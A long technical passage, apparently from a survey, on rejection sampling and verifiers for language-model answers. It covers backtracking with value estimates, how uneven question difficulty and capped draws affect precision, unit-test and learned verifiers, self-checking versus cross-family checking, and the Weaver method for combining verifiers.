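Suppose instead that an answer has two steps. The generator starts with A or B equally often, and both are sound. The second step is sound 90% of the time after A but only 10% of the time after B. With a perfect check, 90% of the answers that pass whole-answer rejection start with A. A program that keeps the first step and redraws only the second until it is sound starts with B half the time, and after B it needs ten attempts on average. It uses an average of 6.6 steps per answer, compared with 4 for whole-answer rejection.

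This difference affects accuracy when the verifier is imperfect. If it checks the second step at the moderate threshold's rates, whole-answer rejection is right 92% of the time and step-by-step rejection 78%. Step-by-step rejection keeps retrying the second step after B, which gives the verifier many chances to accept a faulty one. Whole-answer rejection mostly avoids this because it discards B along with the rejected answer.

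The remedy is to score a partial answer on how likely it is to lead to an acceptable answer, as well as on how sound it is so far. The ideal score, which Rohatgi and colleagues call the value function, is the probability that the generator will produce an acceptable complete answer from that point. If the program accepts each candidate step with probability proportional to its value, it samples from exactly the same distribution as whole-answer rejection. In the two-step example, A has nine times the value of B, so the program would choose A 90% of the time.

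Computing the true value is usually infeasible, so developers train a model to estimate it. They have the generator complete many partial answers, then fit the model to the results. Cobbe and colleagues trained a token-by-token verifier of this kind but used it only to rank finished solutions.

### How small errors compound

Rohatgi and colleagues show that small errors in the estimated values can add up over a long answer. In their first example, the generator writes a string by choosing each letter from *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and a string is acceptable if it contains no *c*. The estimated value is correct unless the latest letter is *a*, in which case it is too high by a factor of 1+ε.

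With ε = 0.1, step-by-step sampling chooses the letter a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This bias is hard to notice in a short string, but a string of 10,000 letters has about 5,238 a's instead of 5,000, when the standard deviation is only about 50. Every string is still acceptable, but the distribution of strings moves further from the intended one as the strings get longer. The total variation distance between the two, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap, is about 0.19 for strings of 100 letters, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000.

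In their second example, the estimate arrives one step late, so it shows whether the previous step was good but not whether the current one is. Step-by-step sampling then gains nothing from the verifier, because all the candidates for the next step have the same estimated value, and the program can no longer change a step once it learns whether that step was good.

### Backtracking

Their remedy, a method called VGB, lets the program undo steps. Half the time, the program leaves its partial answer unchanged, a technical device that makes the process converge. Otherwise it either adds a step or deletes the last one. It adds a particular step with probability proportional to the generator's probability for that step multiplied by the estimated value of the extended answer. It deletes the last step with probability proportional to the estimated value of the current answer.

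Errors in the estimates for partial answers cancel under this rule. If the estimate for a partial answer is twice as high as it should be, VGB doubles the weight on moving into that answer and also on moving back out. If the scores of complete answers are exact, the distribution of the complete answers VGB returns gets arbitrarily close to the target as VGB runs longer. If those scores are also wrong, no method can reach the target exactly, but the errors still don't build up with the length of the answer.

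If every estimated value is within a constant factor of the true value, the basic version of VGB needs a number of moves that grows roughly with the cube of the answer's length, and a modified version reduces this to the square. The computation needed for step-by-step rejection grows only in proportion to length, while for whole-answer rejection it can grow exponentially. VGB is therefore most attractive for long answers when the step checker is unreliable.

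Rohatgi and colleagues tested a faster version of VGB that stops at the first complete answer. Their guarantees do not strictly cover this version. In one task, a small language model trained for the purpose completed sequences of balanced brackets. They compared VGB with versions of best-of-N and rejection sampling that work on blocks of text, with a similar number of generator calls. None of the settings they tried for the other methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety.

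In a second task, Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function. The lengths of VGB's test cases were closer to the target distribution than those from step-by-step rejection, with an error of 70 compared with 92. The two methods were about equal in the types of object they used and the number of distinct test cases.

In a third task, which needed no trained verifier, the same model had to write 32-token sentences without the letter "e". The usual method, locally constrained decoding, blocks every token that would break the rule, so it can leave a sentence with no natural continuation. VGB can delete tokens to get out of these dead ends, and GPT-4o-mini judged its sentences more coherent.

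These gains mostly came with more compute, and the tasks mainly measured how closely the output matched a target distribution. The results support the claim that backtracking limits the build-up of errors, but they do not show that it answers reasoning questions more accurately than rejection sampling with the same compute.

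## What changes when questions differ in difficulty?

The formulas for cost and accuracy apply to one question with a known π. Using a test set's average π instead can give badly wrong results. Suppose that half the questions have π = 0.6 and the other half have π = 0, meaning the generator never answers them correctly. The average is 0.3, as in the running example. Suppose also that the verifier uses the moderate threshold, with T = 0.60 and F = 0.05.

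| | Solvable questions | Hopeless questions | True average | Formula with π = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate s | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.215 | 0.215 |
| Mean draws C | 2.63 | 20 | 11.3 | 4.65 |
| Accuracy A | 0.947 | 0 | 0.474 | 0.837 |

On a hopeless question, every draw is wrong, and the verifier rejects 95% of the draws. The program keeps drawing until the verifier accepts a wrong answer, which takes 20 draws on average, and then returns that answer. Hopeless questions make up half the test set but use 88% of the draws.

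A test with one draw per question would not reveal the problem. Over 10,000 questions, the verifier would accept 1,800 correct answers and 350 wrong ones, as in the running example, so 84% of the accepted answers would be correct. That figure is too high for the whole procedure because the program then redraws on the questions it has not yet answered, and most of those are hopeless.

If T and F are the same for every question and T is larger than F, the true average number of draws is at least what the formula gives for the average π, and the true average accuracy is at most what it gives. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because the mean number of draws is a convex function of π and accuracy is a concave function of π.

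A smooth spread of difficulty has the same effect as hopeless questions, which are an extreme case. If π is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the moderate threshold needs 4.5 draws on average and is right 84% of the time. The formula with π = 0.5 gives 3.1 draws and 92%. With a perfect verifier, the mean number of draws is infinite, because the few questions with π near 0 need so many draws that the average of 1/π diverges.

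### Difficulty in real test sets

In a measured example from Iyengar, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, at least one of ten draws would be correct on 1 − 0.73^10 = 96% of problems. Using the measured solve rate of each problem, the figure is only 61%. The model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, and solving all the others would bring coverage to only 66%.

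The same model's coverage reaches 98% with thousands of draws, so few of these problems are impossible for it. High coverage helps only if the verifier almost never accepts a wrong answer. On a question with π = 0.001, an answer accepted at the moderate threshold is correct only 1.2% of the time.

The share of questions with no correct answer in the stored samples depends on the model and the task. Across the four combinations of small open models and hard test sets that Bae examined, it ranged from 34% for Gemma-2B on MATH to 91% for Llama-3-8B on CodeContests.

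Changing the generator may not help much, because models tend to fail on the same questions. In Iyengar's data, the per-problem solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on 128 MATH problems have a correlation of 0.80, and both models solve 38 of those problems less than 5% of the time. All 175 systems compared on SWE-bench Verified failed on the same 26 of its 500 problems.

Forecasts improve when they allow for unequal difficulty. Iyengar treated each of the 175 systems as one attempt and used the results of 16 of them to predict the coverage of larger groups of the remaining systems. A forecast that treated all problems as equally hard missed by 8.4 percentage points on average, while one that estimated how solve rates were distributed across problems missed by 2.6.

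### When the verifier's rates vary too

T and F can also differ between questions. Suppose every question has π = 0.3 and T = 0.60, but F is 0 on half of them and 0.10 on the other half. Accuracy is then 100% on the first half and 72% on the second, an average of 86%. The formula gives 84% when applied to the average F, so it can underestimate accuracy when only F varies.

When π = 0 and F = 0, the verifier never accepts anything and the program runs forever. Sampling with an exact checker, such as a proof checker, therefore needs a cap on draws, even though the checker never accepts a wrong answer.

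The verifier's rates often vary with difficulty. Iyengar found that a language model judging software patches was more lenient on easy problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Iyengar compared using one judgement per answer with taking a majority vote of nine judgements. With 16 answers per question, the extra judgements raised the success rate by 3.3 points. The forecast gain was 7.3 points when Iyengar used average judge rates, and 3.3 points when Iyengar kept each question's own rates together with its difficulty.

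### Why a late acceptance is a warning

When π is known, an answer accepted on the fiftieth draw is as trustworthy as one accepted on the first. When π is unknown, each rejection is evidence that the question is hard. In the mixed test set, the verifier rejects a draw with probability 0.95 on a hopeless question and 0.62 on a solvable one, so each rejection multiplies the odds that the question is hopeless by 0.95/0.62 = 1.53. An answer accepted at draw n is correct with probability

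0.36 / (0.38 + 0.05 × 1.53^(n−1)).

The table follows the questions that are still unanswered at each draw.

| Draw | Share of questions that are hopeless | Acceptance rate | Accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 21.5% | 84% |
| 2 | 61% | 18.0% | 79% |
| 3 | 70% | 14.9% | 72% |
| 4 | 78% | 12.2% | 64% |
| 5 | 85% | 10.1% | 55% |
| 6 | 89% | 8.5% | 45% |
| 10 | 98% | 5.7% | 13% |
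| 20 | over 99.9% | 5.0% | 0.2% |

The verifier is equally reliable on every draw. Accepted answers get worse on later draws only because the solvable questions tend to be accepted early and are then no longer sampled. An operator can detect this without knowing any true answers, because the acceptance rate falls from one draw to the next. If all questions had the same acceptance rate, the overall rate would stay at 21.5%.

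Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured the effect while studying how to collect training data for mathematical reasoning. They grouped problems by how many attempts the model needed before the verifier accepted an answer, then had human experts and two language models recheck a random sample of the accepted answers.

| Attempts needed | Wrong, by human experts | Wrong, by DS-R1-Qwen-32B | Wrong, by Qwen2.5-72B-IT |
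|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

All three evaluators found more errors among late acceptances, but they disagreed widely about how many, perhaps partly because they defined errors differently. Rao and colleagues are especially concerned with lucky guesses, in which faulty reasoning reaches the right final answer. Such guesses are harmless to someone who needs only the final answer.

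They also prove that the trend must occur in a simple model where the verifier accepts every correct answer and a fixed share of wrong ones, and where all values of π are equally likely beforehand. If the verifier accepts exactly one of N answers, the expected probability that this answer is wrong rises with N, because additional rejections are more likely when π is low, so a larger N lowers the estimate of π.

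The argument depends on the verifier accepting correct answers at a higher rate (T) than wrong ones (F). If T equaled F, a rejection would not be evidence that a question is hard, and answers accepted late would be correct as often as those accepted early.

### A cap as protection

On a single question with known π, a cap on draws saves compute but does not change the precision of the answers. When questions differ in difficulty, a cap also raises precision, because the program abstains more often on hopeless questions, where it can only accept wrong answers. With a cap of 10, it abstains on 0.95^10 = 60% of the hopeless questions but only 0.8% of the solvable ones.

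| Cap | Mean draws | Right | Wrong | No answer | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 18.0% | 3.5% | 78.5% | 84% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 36.1% | 9.1% | 54.8% | 80% |
| 5 | 3.5 | 43.0% | 13.7% | 43.3% | 76% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 47.0% | 22.7% | 30.4% | 67% |
| 25 | 8.5 | 47.4% | 38.8% | 13.9% | 55% |
| None | 11.3 | 47.4% | 52.6% | 0% | 47% |

Capping draws at 10 per question lowers the share of questions answered correctly by less than half a percentage point. It also removes more than half of the wrong answers and saves more than half of the draws, which the operator could use on other questions.

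The protection disappears if the system returns some other answer when it reaches the cap. In the running example, one more unchecked draw was a reasonable fallback because it was correct 30% of the time. In the mixed test set, a question has a 98.6% chance of being hopeless after ten rejections, so such a draw would be correct less than 1% of the time.

The cap on draws should be lower when wrong answers are more harmful. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −k and abstaining scores 0. Ignoring the compute used, another draw is worthwhile only if an answer accepted on it would be correct with probability above k/(k+1). For k = 1 this threshold is 50%, and the table of late acceptances shows that the program should stop after five draws. It should stop after three draws for k = 2 and after one for k = 4. For k = 8 it should abstain without drawing.

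The best number of draws is finite here only because π is unknown. If every question had π = 0.3, accepted answers would be correct 84% of the time, whichever draw they came from. The program should then keep drawing until the verifier accepts an answer if k is below about 5.1, and otherwise not try at all.

The threshold and the cap are best chosen together. On a hopeless question, the program returns a wrong answer with probability 1 − (1−F)^N, which is close to N·F when N·F is small. The strict threshold, with F = 0.01, therefore allows a higher cap. With that threshold and a cap of 25, the program is right on 46.6% of the mixed questions, almost as many as with the moderate threshold and a cap of 10. It is wrong on 12.7% instead of 22.7%, but uses an average of 15 draws instead of 5.3.

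Without a cap on draws, raising the threshold from moderate to strict increases accuracy only from 47% to 48%, while the mean number of draws rises from 11.3 to 54. The program still answers every hopeless question but takes longer.

Bae observed the same loss of protection when replaying stored answers to hard mathematics and coding problems. The problems shared a budget averaging 16 attempts each, and attempts on a problem stopped as soon as the verifier accepted an answer. When a simulated verifier accepted 5% of wrong answers, most of the hopeless problems had a wrong answer accepted before the budget ran out.

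Learned verifiers can do worse on hard questions because they also reject most correct answers. Bae took the problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved less than 30% of the time, allowed an average of two attempts per problem, and set each reward model's threshold to accept about 5% of wrong answers.

| Test set | Verifier | T | Solved | Wrong answer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, 173 problems | Perfect | 1 | 25.6% | 0% |
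| MATH500, 173 problems | Qwen process reward model | 0.54 | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| MATH500, 173 problems | InternLM2 reward model | 0.07 | 2.1% | 8.2% |
| GPQA, 414 problems | Perfect | 1 | 23.3% | 0% |
| GPQA, 414 problems | ArmorRM | 0.05 | 1.0% | 7.8% |

On the GPQA problems, ArmorRM accepted correct and wrong answers at about the same rate. Wrong answers were far more common, so almost all the answers it accepted were wrong.

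### Best-of-N on unequal questions

On a single question where the verifier's ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N with the same average number of draws. This may not hold across questions that differ in difficulty. With a single threshold, rejection sampling uses most of its draws on questions the model has almost no chance of answering correctly, whereas best-of-N uses the same number on every question.

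Suppose the program chooses between the lenient and moderate thresholds with equal probability for each draw, so that T = 0.75 and F = 0.125. Solvable questions take two draws on average and hopeless ones take eight, so the overall mean is five. The program answers 90% of the solvable questions correctly, which is 45% of all questions. Best-of-5 with the same verifier answers 93% of the solvable questions correctly, or 46.5% of all questions.

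With the moderate threshold and a cap of nine draws per question, rejection sampling averages five draws, the same number as best-of-5, and answers 46.7% of questions correctly. It answers 21% incorrectly and abstains on the rest, while best-of-5 answers 53.5% incorrectly. The advantage of rejection sampling here is mainly that it can abstain.

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on whole test sets, best-of-N may have caught up with rejection sampling partly because questions that the generator could rarely solve used many draws without adding correct answers, even with the cap of 25.

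### Unit tests as the verifier

Stroebl and colleagues studied these effects in the most detail, testing how much weak models can improve by retrying until their code passes a test suite. Their verifier was the original unit tests of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks, and they used the extended tests to judge whether a program was correct.

They used at least 200 programs per task and model on HumanEval, and 1,000 for Command Light, a weak model that often failed to produce any passing program. On MBPP they used at least 50. After they removed tasks with unreliable or inconsistent tests, 150 HumanEval tasks and 321 MBPP tasks remained.

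Each model's accuracy with unlimited attempts was estimated from the share of its programs passing the original tests that also passed the extended ones. This share fell almost linearly as models got weaker, across several model families. For some models, the estimated accuracy was below that of a single GPT-4o answer, so they could not match it with any number of retries.

The gap came largely from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the HumanEval tasks and 128 of the MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct, and the relation between model strength and accuracy was steeper when measured on those tasks alone. Tasks on which a model never passed the original tests add uncertainty, so Stroebl and colleagues calculated bounds by assuming that accepted programs on such tasks would be either all correct or all wrong. Command Light still had no passing program on many tasks after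 1,000 attempts.

A manual review of ten incorrect programs that passed the tests shows how the tests could miss errors. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also converted each number to an integer, and the original tests missed this error because they contained only integers. Other programs failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

Incorrect programs that passed were also less readable. For every model tested, they met the prompt's requirements for naming style, comments on each line or length limits less often than correct programs did.

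#### The best number of attempts

In a second experiment, Stroebl and colleagues measured how many attempts are worth making when wrong answers are penalized. For each HumanEval task, the program tried up to K stored answers and returned the first to pass the original tests. It scored 1 if that answer was correct, lost a fixed amount if it was wrong, and scored 0 if nothing passed. They averaged the result over 1,000 random orderings of the answers and did not penalize compute use.

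When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts, K, was at most 5 for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the main comparison. At high enough penalties, the best K was zero. The share of returned programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts because task difficulty was strongly bimodal. The models solved easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard tasks.

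They also built a model with two kinds of task, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. In this model, 58% of tasks are easy, with π = 0.87, and the rest are hard, with π = 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. Bayes' rule then gives:

| Attempt | Chance that the task is easy | Accepted programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 84% |
| 2 | 17% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 42% |
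| Many | close to 0% | 37% |

After one failure, the task is probably hard. The best number of attempts is two if the penalty for an error equals the reward for a success, and one if the penalty is twice the reward. Precision levels off at 37% instead of falling to zero because even the hard tasks are solvable in this model.

The decline was much steeper for some models than for others. The share of wrong programs rose sharply with K for Llama-3.1-70B but gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, so those models could make many more attempts when the penalty for errors was low. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive explanation for the difference.

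#### What applies to learned verifiers

The models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and current models largely solve both benchmarks, so the limit of five attempts may not apply to current systems. The verifier was also a fixed, human-written test suite that accepted essentially all correct programs. It had no threshold to raise, so users could not get higher precision by drawing more samples.

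A learned verifier rejects some correct answers and usually has an adjustable threshold, so its numbers will differ. But when questions differ in difficulty, the same effect occurs with any verifier that accepts some wrong answers, because repeated rejections leave the program working on harder questions, where a larger share of accepted answers is wrong.

### Weak and strong generators

Two error rates are easy to confuse when comparing generators. Stroebl and colleagues found that 1 − A, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, is higher for weak models. However, F, the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, is higher for strong models.

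Iyengar calculated F from the programs Stroebl and colleagues released. On HumanEval, the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. The rank correlation between F and accuracy with one attempt was 0.97 across 17 models on HumanEval and 0.95 across ten models on MBPP.

A likely explanation is that a strong model's wrong programs are often nearly right. They handle ordinary inputs but fail on rare ones that a short test suite omits, while a weak model's mistakes are more often obvious.

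Both findings can hold because strong models produce far fewer wrong answers. Suppose the tests accept every correct program, a weak generator has π = 0.1 and F = 0.015, and a strong one has π = 0.9 and F = 0.31. The tests accept 100 correct and about 14 wrong programs out of 1,000 draws from the weak generator, so 12% of accepted programs are wrong. They accept 900 correct and 31 wrong programs out of 1,000 draws from the strong generator, so only 3.3% are wrong, even though F is about 20 times as high.

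Iyengar describes the rise in F as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' result. Both studies link a model's strength to errors that the tests miss, but Stroebl and colleagues' main result is that the share of accepted programs that are wrong falls as models get stronger.

A developer who changes the generator therefore needs to measure F again. In the example, a developer who switched to the strong generator but kept the old F of 0.015 would expect 0.2% of accepted programs to be wrong, when the true share is 3.3%. If the verifier gives scores, the developer can set a new threshold for each generator, which a fixed pass-or-fail test suite doesn't allow.

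## Which verifiers give a gain, and on which tasks?

A verifier improves on its generator only if it accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. Whether a language model can do this depends on the task, the verifying model, and which model wrote the answers.

### When checking is easier than answering

Some problems take far more work to solve than to check. Solving a Sudoku may require trying many combinations of numbers, but checking a completed grid only requires looking for repeats in each row, column and box. In 3SAT, a logic puzzle, the solver must set each variable to true or false so that every clause in a list is true. No known method solves every large 3SAT puzzle quickly, but checking a proposed solution takes one pass through the list.

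To check a factual claim, a verifier needs much the same knowledge as the generator, because nothing in a sentence such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia" shows whether it is true. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes factual gaps between generating and verifying from computational ones, as in Sudoku, where a solution is easier to check than to find. It also describes an aesthetic gap, as when a reader recognises great prose without being able to write it.

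Even a simple check is no help if the model can't carry it out. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) asked two Llama models to verify sums of several three-digit numbers. The 1-billion-parameter model did much worse as the sums got longer, while the 3-billion-parameter model stayed accurate. The smaller model recovered most of its lost accuracy when it could write and run a short program to do the sum.

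### The first systematic measurement

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic measurement of how much models gain by checking their own answers. They define the generation–verification gap as the accuracy of the answers that pass the check minus the accuracy of all the answers, calculated for each question and then averaged. A larger gap is better by this definition, but *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* uses the same name for a shortfall from coverage, which should be small.

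Song and colleagues also report a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest possible gain, 1−π. At the moderate threshold of the running example, the gap is 0.837 − 0.3 = 0.537 and the relative gap is 0.537/0.7 = 0.767.

The tests used base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and checked each answer once. One type of check scored each answer by the probability the model assigned to the word "Correct". In others, the model reasoned about the answer before grading it, or compared answers in a knockout tournament.

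On GSM8K and MATH, the smallest models gained nothing from nearly all of these checks, even though they could solve some of the problems. When models reasoned before grading answers from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose steadily, roughly in line with the logarithm of their training compute. The checks based on the probability of "Correct" were less dependable and sometimes gave no gain even for models with 14 or 32 billion parameters.

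The gain depended on the task as well as the model. On 288 four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, Qwen-2-72B solved 8.8% unaided, and 25.8% of the answers that passed its own check were correct. The three smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models could not reason well enough to apply the rules, and that they had probably seen many checked mathematics solutions in training but few checked Sudoku grids.

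On Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions, the 72-billion-parameter model was right 41% of the time. Checking changed accuracy by less than one percentage point for Qwen-2 models of every size.

When one model checked another's answers, the gain grew with the size of the verifier and shrank with the size of the generator. Song and colleagues attribute the decline with generator size to stronger models making errors that are harder to detect. Some of the decline would occur anyway, because a more accurate generator leaves fewer errors to remove.

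Different checks by the same model often disagreed, so combining them helped. For Qwen-2-72B, three types of check gave gains of 2.1 to 2.5 points each, and keeping only the answers that passed all three gave a gain of 3.7 points.

### Verifier gain

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, extended these comparisons to 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including models trained to follow instructions and to reason at length. They used nine benchmarks:

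- mathematics: GSM8K and AIME
- logic and calculation: Sudoku, 3SAT and matrix multiplication
- knowledge and common sense: GPQA, CommonsenseQA, and the science and social science parts of MMLU, a set of exam questions

Each verifier reasoned about an answer and then judged it "correct" or "incorrect", so there was no threshold to adjust.

They measured each pair of models by its verifier gain, which is the verifier's precision minus the generator's accuracy. They used the precision formula for a single question, but calculated π, T and F over all the questions in a benchmark together. The metric therefore takes little compute, because it needs only one round of answers and checks.

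To test the metric, they ran rejection sampling with 12 models, the three smallest from each of four families. They paired each model as generator with every model as verifier, including itself, for a total of 144 pairs. The generator drew up to ten answers, stopping when the verifier accepted one. If the verifier accepted none, the program returned the last answer. Pairs with a higher verifier gain also improved more in practice. The correlation was much stronger with ten draws than with three, as expected for a metric that describes unlimited redrawing.

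A correlation shows that the metric ranks pairs well, but not that it predicts the size of the gain. Pooling can make the prediction far too high. In the earlier mixed test set, where half the questions are hopeless, the metric predicts gains of 36, 54 and 60 points for the lenient, moderate and strict thresholds. Redrawing until acceptance gains only 14, 17 and 18 points, which is the predicted order but less than half the predicted size.

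Iyengar's data on real judges show a similar difference. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote 100 answers to each MATH500 problem, and 78% were correct. A judge picked at random from a pool of eight language models accepted 93.1% of the correct answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones. With these rates, the pooled formula gives a precision of 87%, a gain of 9 points. When the program returned a random accepted answer to each problem, it was right about 81% of the time, a gain of only 3 points.

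A verifier can score well on pooled data by recognising easy questions. Suppose a verifier accepts every answer to the solvable questions in the mixed test set and rejects every answer to the hopeless ones. Its pooled precision is 60%, twice the generator's accuracy, but redrawing does not improve accuracy because the verifier never separates a correct answer from a wrong one on the same question. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found that the area under a patch verifier's ROC curve was 0.79 pooled over tasks and 0.75 within tasks.

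The metric can also rank generators in the wrong order if their successes are spread differently over the questions. A generator that was right 40% of the time on every question would gain 49 points from the moderate threshold. The metric ranks it below the generator in the mixed test set, which has a predicted gain of 54 points but an actual gain of 17. This error probably affected the 144 pairs less, because all the generators answered the same questions and the same questions tend to be hard for different models.

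Song and colleagues' gap avoids the pooling problem by comparing answers within each question, but it needs many answers per question. A developer could use verifier gain to shortlist pairs and then run rejection sampling on a few of them.

### Tasks that gain, and the case of facts

Across all the pairings, Lu and colleagues found larger gains on Sudoku, 3SAT, GSM8K and AIME than on matrix multiplication and the knowledge benchmarks. They note that there is no shortcut for checking a matrix product comparable to the one for checking a Sudoku grid.

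The gains more likely arose because the problem and the proposed solution contain everything a verifier needs to check the answer. It can test a Sudoku grid against the rules, or rework a line of arithmetic, without recalling anything specific to that problem. Computational complexity theory doesn't explain much of the gains because the puzzles were too small. The 3SAT puzzles had at most eight variables, so a solver could try every combination (at most 256), and the Sudoku grids had only 12 empty cells out of 81.

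Tasks that models solved more often were also easier for them to judge. These tasks tended to gain more from verification when a different model checked the answers, but accuracy on a task was unrelated to the gain when a model checked its own.

Gains on facts are near zero, except that a verifier can help when a model has learned to recognise a fact but can't yet recall it. Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on ten differently worded sentences about each. The models could tell whether a proposed answer was correct before they could produce it. This gap usually closed with more training, but in one small model it never did.

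Rejection sampling can improve accuracy on factual questions only when the model has partly learned the fact. The model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones if it has barely seen the fact in training, and it already answers correctly if it has learned the fact well.

Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash with share index closing prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time. It accepted 80% of the correct scores the researchers proposed and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. With π = 0.5, T = 0.80 and F = 0.12, the formula gives a precision of 87%.

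That figure is probably too high for rejection sampling. The researchers made up the wrong scores, whereas a generator's own wrong scores are ones the model finds plausible, and models are worse at rejecting plausible errors. In a test on weekly music charts, models accepted a wrong song more often if it had held the same position a few weeks earlier or later than if it came from elsewhere in the top ten. This may be one reason Song and colleagues found almost no gain when they had models check their own trivia answers.

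Facts that change over time cause another kind of false acceptance. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a new answer to one of the invented questions, the models gave the new answer but often accepted the old one as well. A verifier may therefore accept outdated answers that the generator would no longer produce.

More reasoning did not help much with verifying facts. It made GPT 5.4 more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements. Smaller versions of the same models lost more of their ability to reject incorrect statements than to accept correct ones, which is a drawback in a verifier.

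### Why models gain little from checking themselves

Lu and colleagues had models check their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from models in a different family. Self-checking gave the smallest gains and cross-family checking the largest. The difference was greatest for the strong reasoning models, Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 models, which gained almost nothing from checking their own answers.

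The false positive rate explains much of this. Models that solved more problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. They were also more accurate judges overall in all three cases, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed the rise in false positives.

The comparison is imperfect because the generators differ as well as the relationship between generator and verifier. A strong model checking itself verifies only its own answers, which are mostly correct, while its cross-family average includes answers from much weaker models. Some of the advantage of cross-family checking may therefore come from weaker generators, whose answers contain more errors to remove.

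Lu and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing how similar the two models' solutions were in 24 same-family pairs and 108 cross-family pairs. They converted each solution into a vector that represents its content and measured how close the two models' vectors were. The more similar the solutions, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. Among cross-family pairs, the gain also fell as similarity rose. Same-family gains were too small to show a clear trend.

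They repeated the analysis using the probability that the verifier assigned to the generator's text. They subtracted each generator's average because some generators write text that any model would assign a high probability. This also removes much of the effect of generator strength. The cross-family results stayed the same, which supports the view that similarity itself leads verifiers to accept wrong answers.

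#### The effect of reasoning training

Lu and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after reasoning training, which raised accuracy by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. When the trained models judged their own answers, they rejected fewer correct ones but accepted more wrong ones, and the gain from verification fell. The trained models, especially Qwen3, became better at judging answers from other model families.

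They suggest this is because reasoning models already check their work while answering. They searched the answers for phrases such as "wait", "let me check" and "that's wrong", and found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's. Such phrases appeared in only 1–2% of answers from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which did gain somewhat from checking themselves.

In the running example, suppose the generator checks its drafts at the moderate threshold's rates and redrafts until one passes, so that 83.7% of its final answers are right. A further check that repeats the same verdicts leaves accuracy unchanged, but one with the same rates whose mistakes are independent of the generator's own check raises it to 98.4%.

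The phrase count supports this explanation only indirectly. A model can write "wait" without checking anything, and a check can fail to find the error. The four families also differ in size, training data and accuracy. A more direct test would stop a reasoning model from checking its work while it answers, then measure whether a separate self-check becomes more useful.

Song and colleagues found that self-checking improves with scale, which seems to conflict with these results. But they studied only base models, mostly from older families, and base models have not had the training that appears to remove the gain.

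### Judges, reward models and combined verifiers

A separate verifier can be a prompted judge, a reward model or a combination of several verifiers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* compares these options on 100 answers per question from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Every method that uses the 100 answers, except majority voting, chooses among them with a verifier, as in best-of-N.

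| Method | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, unchecked | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% |
| Majority voting | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% |
| Self-checking | 78.1% | 43.1% | 82.0% | 69.5% |
| Top-ranked reward model | 78.2% | 49.7% | 86.0% | 77.0% |
| Average of ten top reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 88.1% | 71.4% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% |
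| Coverage with 100 answers | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% |

The reward model that ranked highest on a public leaderboard did not improve accuracy on MATH500, but it added between 3 and 7 points on the other sets. On three of the four sets, averaging ten leading reward models was worse than using the top one alone. The verifiers varied widely in quality, and a plain average gives the poor ones as much weight as the good ones.

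#### How Weaver combines verifiers

Weaver, the method the paper introduces, combines 33 reward models and judges, giving more weight to the accurate ones. It first converts every score to a yes or no and discards verifiers whose results are almost all yes or almost all no. It then estimates the T and F of each remaining verifier from how often the verifiers agree. It uses a small set of labelled questions only to estimate the overall share of correct answers and set the cut-offs.

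Agreement carries information about accuracy because accurate verifiers tend to say yes to the same answers. If verifiers i and j make independent mistakes, the probability that both accept an answer is

πT_iT_j + (1−π)F_iF_j.

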